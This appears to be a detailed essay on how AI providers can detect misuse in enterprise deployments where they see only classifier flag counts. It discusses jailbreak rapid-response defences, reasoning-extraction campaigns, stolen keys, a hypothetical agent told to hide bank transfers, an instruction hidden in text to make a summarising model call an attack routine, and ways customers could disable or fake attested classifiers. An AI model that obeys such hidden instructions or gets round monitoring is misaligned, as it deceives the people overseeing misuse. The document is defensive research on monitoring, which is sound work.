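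Clio can also miss rare misuse. The 200 daily uses of the new technique make up one in every 10,000 sessions, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the algorithm may group rare topics badly and that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also say it cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

### From patterns to investigations

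By 2025, Anthropic was combining Clio with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find concerns about an account. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to monitor desktop control and possible cyber misuse. It can reveal behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation.

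The most novel case in Anthropic's April 2025 report was a commercial operation that ran more than 100 social media accounts for political clients and used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Political manipulation was a known harm, but earlier operations had mostly used language models to write the posts. Asking whether an invented person would like a post hardly looks dangerous by itself. Investigators used Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers on the cases in the report, and Anthropic describes their work as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses. Anthropic (2025) adds that a dedicated team studies sophisticated cases and helps improve the defences against them.

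An example in the September 2026 report shows how poorly a count would measure an attacker's progress. A rival AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger operation. If a classifier had flagged all 12,000 requests, the provider would have seen an enormous spike on the day of the test, but couldn't have learned from it which techniques worked. Anthropic needed to compare the requests with the answers to find that out.

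These reports show that investigators with access to content can discover new kinds of misuse, but not how often they do. Anthropic cannot list the cases it missed, and it chose the published ones partly because they were notable.

### What one example is worth

Once investigators have an example, they may be able to build a defence quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* using jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide help it should refuse. They assumed developers would not stop every new jailbreak in advance, and measured how well a system could block a whole family of them after its operators had seen only a few.

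The researchers used six known jailbreaking strategies against three language models, each protected by a classifier that checked incoming prompts. For every strategy, they gave the defenders one or more successful examples. They then prompted a language model to write 1,000 variations that kept the strategy but asked for different harmful things. The most effective of five defences was to train the classifier on the examples, the variations and harmless prompts.

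With one example of each strategy, this defence cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type by 99.6% on average, and that of deliberately altered versions by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from the variations. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% succeeded when the classifier was trained on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when it also had the full set of variations. The system refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

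If all 200 daily sessions using the new technique would otherwise succeed, a 93.6% reduction would leave about 13 successful ones. The provider might therefore need the text of only one session to build a useful defence, but a count includes no text to train on. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because the test used published strategies and the researchers wrote the altered versions themselves. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways around it.

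The experiment also assumes that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak by examining the model's answer, which is the hardest step for a provider that receives only flags. Even a fast response comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm, so Peng and colleagues expect the approach to work best when individual failures do little damage.

### Searching old records for attacks nobody noticed

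In computer security, a zero-day attack exploits a software flaw before the flaw becomes public. Antivirus programs usually recognise malicious files by signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, so at first they have no signature for a zero-day attack. The attack can still be discovered after it has begun.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for zero-day attacks in data from the antivirus company Symantec. They began with flaws that were already public and found the antivirus signatures for attacks that exploited them. From 225 million antivirus detections, they collected the hashes of the files those signatures had caught, then looked for the same hashes in 32 billion older reports of programs downloaded to 11 million computers. A malicious file that appeared before the flaw it exploited became public was evidence of a zero-day attack.

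The search found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in this way, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public. Symantec had the evidence throughout, but nobody could recognise it until the signatures existed.

The search worked because the download record covered both harmless and malicious programs, including files that no antivirus program had recognised at the time. The record of detections could not have dated the attacks by itself, since it had no entries from before the signatures. A flag-only provider has the equivalent of that detection record. If it discovers a new technique in December and trains a classifier to recognise it, it cannot run the classifier on an entry such as "offensive cyber, high severity, 4 November", and it has no entries for sessions that the old classifier missed.

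A customer that keeps its prompts could search them with the new classifier, but only as far back as its records go. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards requires 30 days of records. Of the 18 zero-day attacks, 17 began more than 30 days before the flaw became public, so 30 days of records would not have covered their start.

The download reports contained hashes, times and web addresses rather than the programs, which suggests that customers could send the provider a hash of every prompt instead of its text. But two prompts have the same hash only if they are identical. Bilge and Dumitras missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported from the same years. Most of the attacks they couldn't identify used files that changed from one copy to the next. Rewording a prompt is easier than altering a program, so a search for matching hashes would probably miss most variations of a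 new technique.

### Discovery in other places

A provider can learn about new misuse outside the deployments it cannot read. For example, it can find a new technique in consumer chats, train a classifier on it, and send the updated classifier to every customer. Anthropic also monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, compares its own data with industry reports, and pays outside researchers to find weaknesses. Red teams, testers who deliberately attack a system, can find other weaknesses before release.

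This is a good answer to the argument against counts because it is consistent with the conclusion that counts alone rarely reveal new misuse, and relies on other sources for the missing information. Once the classifier has a category for the new technique, counts become more useful because the provider can use them to see how many deployments are affected and whether the numbers are growing. But this approach only works for misuse that also appears somewhere a person can read it.

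Stolen keys are a favourable case for detection. Anthropic describes criminals who moved their existing work to a victim's key as soon as they stole it. Another group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. These attackers did much the same work as they would have done through their own accounts, so a classifier trained on their earlier sessions could plausibly recognise the later ones. The same applies to publicly circulating jailbreaks and to attack software that anyone can download.

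Peng and colleagues similarly argue that discoveries by researchers and curious users help most when these users outnumber malicious ones and find the same kinds of jailbreak. A careful attacker may have a technique that no one else has found and use it sparingly. Of the 18 zero-day flaws, 15 were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before becoming public, and several against only one. Someone with such a valuable technique has little reason to try it in a consumer chat that the provider's staff can read.

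Attackers also choose models according to their defences. Anthropic reports that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Investigators may therefore learn little about misuse of one model by studying misuse of another. If people misused a model such as Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use, for something that weaker models can't do, that misuse would not appear in consumer traffic.

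Misuse that depends on a company's own systems is the least likely to appear elsewhere. A bank employee might tell an AI agent to hide unauthorised transfers in the bank's payment software, or an attacker might write an invoice that manipulates a particular accounting agent. Neither has a close counterpart in consumer chats, where nobody has access to those systems. A provider could build an imitation payment system and pay a red team to attack it, but would need the bank's help to make it realistic.

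## What can be added to counts without releasing prompts

If a bank employee uses an AI agent to hide unauthorised transfers, the evidence may exist only in the bank's own records. The bank can search those records and tell the provider something about the result without handing over any prompts. The table lists four things customers could add to flag counts, from least to most revealing.

| Addition | What the provider receives | Problem it reduces | Problem it leaves |
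|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on flags | One label per flag | Nobody knows how many flags are real | Misuse that the classifier missed |
| A new search of stored logs | New counts for past days | Old flags can't show when a newly discovered technique began | Techniques that nobody has described yet |
| Summaries written at the customer's site | Short descriptions of groups of sessions | Fixed categories hide what has changed | Misuse that is rare at each customer |
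| Chosen examples | The text of a few sessions | Nobody can study or train on a count | How common the technique is |

### Verdicts on flags

A disposition is the customer's verdict on a flag after review, such as confirmed misuse or false alarm. If reviewers judge accurately and examine either every flag or a random sample, the provider can estimate the classifier's precision:

precision ≈ confirmed flags ÷ reviewed flags

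The 200 deployments in the running example produce about 60,500 flags in 30 days. If customers review a random 6,000 of them and confirm 48, the estimated precision is 0.8%, with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points. The provider can then estimate that 480 of the 60,500 flags were real, give or take 70.

Confirmed flags also reveal a change in misuse much sooner than raw flags do. If misuse doubles, confirmed flags rise from 16 a day to 32, an increase of four standard deviations on the first day. The same doubling takes about 71 days to show in the total number of raw flags. If customers reviewed only a random tenth of their flags, or about one a day each, the doubling would still show within six days.

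A classifier update that raises the false-positive rate doesn't affect this trend, because reviewers dismiss the extra flags, but an update that changes the classifier's sensitivity does affect it. Dispositions also provide no information about misuse that the classifier didn't flag.

The base-rate problem can persist after review because reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 2,000 false flags, they add 20 false confirmations a day to the 16 real ones.

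### What customers report back

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards appears to collect dispositions in some form. In its September announcement, Anthropic did not mention any report back, but the November beta includes one. According to Abdullahi, a security team seems to have seven calendar days to respond on Anthropic's own platform.

He does not list the answers a team can give, or explain what happens if it gives none. If customers only acknowledge that they have dealt with a case, Anthropic can't calculate precision from their responses. A single verdict on a Safety Case might also cover both harmful and harmless sessions.

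OpenAI's version requires less disclosure, because customers choose whether to tell the company anything about an alert. Customers have little reason to appeal false flags that led to no action, so OpenAI may never hear about most of them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

### Missing, inconsistent and self-serving verdicts

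A security team with limited time will review the most severe flags first. Suppose the team reviews only the 400 high-severity flags among the 2,016 raised each day, and 12 of those are real, a precision of 3%. A provider that applied this figure to all the flags would estimate 60 real ones a day, nearly four times the true number.

Without further assumptions, the provider knows only that between 12 and 1,628 flags were real, with the low end assuming that every unreviewed flag was false and the high end that every one was real. Customers can narrow this range with little effort by reviewing every high-severity flag and a small random sample of the others. The provider can then scale up the results from the sample.

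Differences in review time introduce a similar bias. A reviewer may clear a novelist's question in two minutes but need a week to confirm that someone has stolen an employee's password. Early verdicts will then include a disproportionate share of false alarms, so the latest week will look safer than it was.

Customers also need to agree on what the verdicts mean. When a security firm's staff test a client's network with permission, one reviewer may enter "false alarm" because nobody did anything wrong, and another may enter "confirmed" because the classifier correctly recognised an attack. If 100 of the daily flags are authorised tests and customers confirm half of them, the confirmed total is 66, instead of the 16 it would be if they confirmed none of the tests. Separate labels for authorised work, for agents that exceeded their instructions, and for cases the reviewer couldn't decide would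 prevent much of this confusion. The last label matters for customers who can't read the sealed records and have no good logs of their own.

Self-interest is harder to correct. A company whose key was stolen will probably report honestly because it wants the thief caught. But a company whose own managers approved the misuse will call it a false alarm, and a bank may hesitate to confirm anything it would then have to explain to a regulator. If a quarter of customers never confirmed a flag, the total of confirmed flags would be too low, but the provider could still follow the trend as long as those customers' reporting habits stayed the same.

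Other security companies review the content when a customer disputes a flag. *False Positive Reports*, from the cloud-security company Netskope, describes how customers submit the flagged text and suggest a different category. Netskope then accepts the complaint, rejects it or concludes that its detection engine needs improvement. Microsoft asks customers who can't resolve errors made by its Azure AI Content Safety classifier to send a description, the context, and screenshots or logs. A provider that can't see the content can't check a customer's verdict this way.

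With the customer's agreement, it could instead test the reviewers by inserting artificial misuse sessions into the traffic and counting how many they confirm. Airports test their staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The test would catch careless reviewers and teams that dismiss everything, but not a team that dismisses only the cases that embarrass its employer.

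### Searching stored logs again

If customers still have their old prompts, a provider can count past uses of a newly discovered technique. Suppose Anthropic's investigators discover a technique in consumer chats on 1 December and finish a classifier for it on 11 December. The classifier searches every customer's 30-day log. The logs hold 60 million sessions in total, so even a false-positive rate of one in a million produces 60 false flags, or about 14 a week.

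If there were 24, 54 and 174 flags in the three full weeks from 11 November, about 10, 40 and 160 of them are probably real. The customers have disclosed only a few new numbers, but from them the provider has learned that the technique was spreading before anyone knew it existed and that its use was growing fourfold each week.

While the provider spent ten days building the classifier, customers deleted their ten oldest days of records. If the provider had asked them on 1 December to stop deleting, the search could have gone back to 1 November. If the technique already appears on the oldest day in the log, the provider knows only that it started earlier.

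Searching stored logs can also replace a month-long bridging period, because the old classifier has already flagged the same traffic.

Somebody still has to supply the pattern, just as Symantec's records could reveal zero-day attacks only once signatures for them existed. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, observes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. Such a system also needs the pattern, and if that doesn't turn up outside these deployments, it has to come from a customer that has found the attack and is willing to describe it.

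Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already scans stored data, but Anthropic has not said whether it will run newer classifiers on older records. Customers would pay part of the cost of this rescanning, because their cloud providers charge them for reading stored data.

Customers may also worry about what else the provider could search for. A classifier that counts sessions involving a type of malware could also count sessions about a planned merger. They would probably want to approve each new category, or have an outside body do so, and approval takes time when an attack is spreading.

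### Summaries written at the customer's site

Clustering software can look for patterns that nobody has described. A customer could run a system like Anthropic's Clio and keep the conversations in its own environment. The provider would receive the title and size of each group of similar conversations, for example "rebuilding a program until antivirus software stops detecting it, 60 sessions". At the cost reported for Clio, analyzing 10,000 sessions a day would cost about $5 a day.

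Clustering can reveal new techniques that counts in fixed categories miss, but each customer can only cluster its own conversations. If 200 new attack sessions are spread evenly over 200 deployments, each deployment has only one, and a single session can't form a cluster. Even if five customers had 40 sessions each, they would all be below Clio's usual minimum of 50.

A title can also reveal a secret. "Financing the purchase of a Swiss drug company, 60 sessions" contains no prompt, but it could move a share price. A customer's staff could approve each title before release, which is practical for a short weekly list. They could limit the titles to flagged sessions, about ten a day at a typical deployment, though this would exclude anything the classifier missed.

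The summarising model could instead fill in a form with set answers to questions such as which tool the user employed and what kind of system they targeted. That leaks less, but it restores some of the fixed categories that the summaries were supposed to replace. An attacker could also hide an instruction in the text the model reads, telling it to describe the session as routine maintenance.

### Releasing a few examples

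A customer that finds a serious attack may give the provider the text of one or two sessions. The provider would then have an example to study and to train a classifier on, which counts cannot provide. The customer can first remove names and figures or rewrite the session with an invented company. It could then run the rewritten session through the existing classifier and compare the score with the original's, although a similar score would not guarantee that the rewriting had preserved the attack method.

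Released examples are a poor guide to how common a technique is, because customers choose them for their own reasons. A customer appealing a suspension will send its most innocent-looking sessions, while one that wants help with an intruder will send the worst. Misuse by insiders may never appear in the examples.

A customer that releases an example for the provider to read would have to agree separately to its use in training classifiers, because Anthropic doesn't train them on data stored under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Lawyers may also object, since a court can order a company to hand over text it holds. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats.

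A single release is most valuable when combined with stored logs. If one manufacturer shares an example, the provider can use it to build a classifier that counts uses of the technique in stored logs at all 200 customers. The provider can then learn what the attack is and how far it has spread, while the other 199 customers disclose only numbers.

### How much a count gives away

Counts can be sensitive too. If a bank that almost never has flags for stolen credentials reports 40, anyone who sees the figure can guess that an intruder has got in.

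Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one contributor. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). A procedure adds random noise to the result so that, for any two datasets that differ by one contribution and any set S of possible results,

probability of a result in S with the contribution ≤ e^ε × probability of a result in S without it

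and the same inequality holds with the two datasets exchanged. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so adding or removing one session can't make any result more than 2.72 times as likely.

The amount of noise depends on where it enters. If customers don't want anyone to see a true report, software can randomise each session's report before sending it. With ε = 1, it reports truthfully whether there was a flag 73% of the time and reports the opposite 27% of the time. From two million sessions with 2,016 real flags, the provider would receive about 539,000 reports of a flag. It knows the probabilities, so it can subtract the expected number of false reports and scale up the remainder. But the standard deviation of the estimate is

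√(2,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) ÷ (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 1,360

A doubling of misuse would add 16 flags. Even a doubling of total flags would be a rise of only about 1.5 standard deviations.

Adding noise once to the total is far more accurate. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. With ε = 1, its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4 flags, which is negligible compared with the ordinary chance variation of 45 flags a day.

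Somebody must calculate the total before adding the noise, and customers may not trust anyone to see the individual counts. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method of adding numbers without revealing them. In a simple version, each pair of deployments shares a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. A bank with 12 flags and a hospital with 7 might use 5,831. The bank sends 5,843 and the hospital sends −5,824. Neither number alone reveals a count, but they add up to 19, the true total. With 200 deployments, all the random numbers cancel in the same way.

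*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) extends this idea so that the sum can still be computed if some participants disconnect midway. Each deployment can also add a small share of the noise, so nobody sees the exact total.

### Protecting a whole customer

So far, ε has protected one session. A bank may care more about hiding whether it had an incident, which could involve dozens of flags. To hide that, the provider has to protect the customer's entire contribution, which is possible only if that contribution is capped. If the cap is 30 flags a day per deployment, the noise must be 30 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 42.

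Combined with chance variation of 45, this gives a total standard deviation of about 62. A 10% rise in flags across the pool would still be 3.3 standard deviations above the expected count on the first day, down from 4.5. Detecting the doubling of misuse would take about 134 days instead of 71.

That calculation allows a new ε of 1 every day. A session contributes to only one day's total, but a customer contributes to all of them, so the customer's privacy losses add up. By the simplest accounting, 30 daily reports with ε = 1 amount to ε = 30, which is almost no protection. More careful accounting gives a lower figure, but the loss still grows with every report.

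The limit of 30 also hides large local rises. A biology firm that normally has 200 flags a day would still report 30 if that number rose. If an intruder raised a bank's flags from 10 to 50, the bank would report only 30.

Secure aggregation hides the individual counts that earlier calculations relied on, so the provider could no longer compare each deployment with its own baseline or notice which one had gone silent. Instead, each deployment could calculate how far its count was from its baseline and submit the difference, the difference squared, and a 1 to show that it had reported. The three secure sums would give the provider the overall rise, how unevenly it was spread across sites, and how many sites took part. The extra sums would need extra noise. The provider would still have to warn every customer, because it wouldn't know which ones were affected.

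A dishonest deployment could submit −5,000 to cancel a real rise, and no one would see the number. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's *Prio* (2017) shows how participants can prove that their hidden numbers lie within an agreed range. This limits the damage, but a deployment could still submit a false number within that range.

OpenAI uses individual alerts to decide on enforcement, so it needs to know which account triggered each one, and a secure sum could not provide that. Secure sums would be more useful for combining totals across Amazon, Google and Anthropic, because none of them needs to know which of the others' customers were flagged.

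### Hiding small counts

Statistical offices often protect people's privacy by withholding any count below a minimum, such as ten. This conflicts with early warning, because a new attack starts small. If a technique appears once in the first week and doubles every week, its weekly counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a minimum of ten hides it for the first four weeks.

What the provider sees depends on whether the rule for hiding small numbers is applied before or after counts are pooled. If 50 hospitals each have four flags in an unusual category and each applies the rule to its own figures, the provider sees none of these flags. If they add their counts securely and then apply the rule to the total, it sees 200. With separate counts for ten categories at each deployment, a typical count is about one, so hiding small numbers before pooling would erase most of the data.

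A minimum count is least acceptable for the most serious categories, because a single credible attempt to build a biological weapon needs an immediate response that a privacy rule designed for statistics should not delay. Such cases belong in the alert system, where the customer has already accepted that the provider will learn about individual events.

### Finding unknown items privately

Researchers have also studied how to discover popular items in private data without a prior list of them. Google's RAPPOR, which Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova presented in *RAPPOR* (2014), was an early large-scale attempt to collect text privately, though it still relied on a list of candidates. Software on a person's computer converts a piece of text, such as the address of a browser's home page, into a pattern of ones and zeros and randomly changes some of them before sending the pattern. Google then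 tested which candidate addresses best explained all the patterns together. From about 14 million Chrome reports, it found 31 unexpected home pages, which can be a sign that unwanted software has changed the browser's settings.

The method needed a list of candidate texts, which made it unsuitable for unknown text. Fanti, Pihur and Erlingsson (2016) removed this requirement in *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown*. In their version, each participant also sends randomised reports of short fragments from its text. The collector works out which fragments tend to occur together, joins them into possible complete texts, and tests those against the reports of the whole text.

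Both versions randomise the data before anyone else sees it, so they need very large groups. For two million sessions and ε = 1, the error is 1,360, so even a phrase on a known list would have to appear in more than 4,000 sessions to stand out by three standard deviations. Reconstructing an unknown phrase would take more. The 200 daily sessions with a new technique would be far too few for either.

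Cryptographic methods can find much smaller groups. In *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (2021), Boneh, Boyle and colleagues split each participant's text into two coded halves and send them to two servers that must not share what they receive. The servers build up possible texts one bit at a time and abandon any beginning that too few participants have in common. In a test, they found the 200 most popular strings among 400,000 in 54 minutes. (A heavy hitter is an item that many participants hold.)

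The minimum group size is then a choice. To satisfy differential privacy too, the servers must add noise and release an item only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. If each session contributes one item, a standard formula for that threshold is

1 + ln(1 ÷ 2δ) ÷ ε

where δ (delta) is the small probability of revealing an item that only one session contained. With ε = 1 and δ of one in a billion, the threshold is about 21. If each customer may submit only one item, the same threshold protects whole customers, and an item must appear at roughly 21 of the 200 deployments.

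A poisoned code library that reached 50 customers could meet that threshold, and the provider would learn the library's name even if no one had suspected it beforehand. Software at each site would have to identify the libraries used in suspicious sessions and choose which name to submit. The method would not work for reworded prompts because it counts only exact matches.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy to describe what groups of AI conversations are about. It groups the conversations with a clustering method that includes noise, then selects keywords that are common enough within a group to survive more noise. A language model then writes each group's description from these keywords, without seeing the conversations. In the paper's comparison with a pipeline modelled on Clio, the private version still produced meaningful descriptions and held up better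 against a test designed to detect leaks.

Small groups disappear here too, because a group with fewer than about 21 conversations could not safely contribute a keyword at the settings above. Dividing ε between clustering and several keywords raises that minimum further. Urania also has to process the actual conversations. It would miss misuse spread thinly across customers if it ran separately at each one, and running it once for everybody would require gathering all the customers' text in one place.

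### OpenAI's private inference trial

Confidential computing could provide such a place. The processor keeps a program and its data in an isolated area of memory that the machine's operator can't read. Before sending anything, a customer can ask for remote attestation, which is a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the software running there.

OpenAI is testing this approach for ordinary use of its models. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) describes a closed trial of Private Inference, which chief executive Sam Altman announced on 25 November. Requests and answers stay inside an isolated hardware environment, and outsiders can verify its access controls. The project's leader called the trial a first stage and said OpenAI was obtaining more computing capacity for it. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* adds that OpenAI has not disclosed the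 technical design, the participants or a launch date.

Hiding prompts during processing removes the provider's last chance to read them, so its safety checks would also have to run inside the protected area. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards, and that privacy need not reduce safety.

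The most interesting possibility for pooling is a shared protected area. Several customers could send encrypted sessions to one program that compares them and releases only approved findings. The program could recognise one attacker at several companies and group 200 similar sessions from 200 companies. OpenAI hasn't announced anything like this, and banks that refuse to let another vendor store their text might refuse this too.

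Their caution would be reasonable, because *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users of such systems still have to trust the hardware maker, network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. Purely cryptographic methods, which compute on encrypted data, would reduce the need for that trust, but *OpenPcc* (2026) concludes that they remain too slow for large language models.

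### Checking that the classifier ran

Gogia considers this kind of monitoring entirely feasible but thinks the hard part is verifying it. Metz reports that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the cloud service runs the scanning software, so a customer has little opportunity to change it. A customer running the model on its own hardware could lower the classifier's sensitivity, delete flags or skip the classifier.

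If software reports its own version label or hash, an altered program can send those of the original. Remote attestation is stronger because a chip reports the hash instead. The provider sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing that number and a hash of the program it has loaded. The random number shows that the statement is new. The provider compares the hash with that of the approved classifier, and accepts flags only if they carry a signature from that program.

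This proves that the right classifier was running, but not that it checked all the traffic, since the customer might run a second copy of the model without it. To prevent that, the provider can encrypt the model and release the key only to an attested program that runs both the model and the classifier. Every answer then has to come from a program that also checks it. Numbering the reports in sequence would reveal any that the customer withheld.

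Customers can use the same evidence to protect themselves. If an independent auditor has read the program's code and published its hash, a bank can confirm that the software on its machines sends only the agreed fields. Each update needs a new review and a new hash, which slows the response to a new attack.

Attestation is weakest on machines in the customer's own building, where a provider needs it most. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, extracted secret attestation keys from modern Intel and AMD systems by attaching a device to the memory connection. The equipment cost less than $1,000. A customer with such a key could falsely attest that the approved classifier was running. Few hospitals would attempt this, but a hostile government with its own copy of the model might.

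Hidden test sessions provide a check that doesn't depend on the chip. If a customer is deleting one flag in ten at random, 30 test sessions that should each raise a flag have about a 96% chance of exposing the deletions. The tests have to look like ordinary work and arrive through ordinary accounts, because a customer that recognises a test can let its flag through and delete the rest. On a disconnected network, somebody inside the customer's organisation would have to enter the tests.
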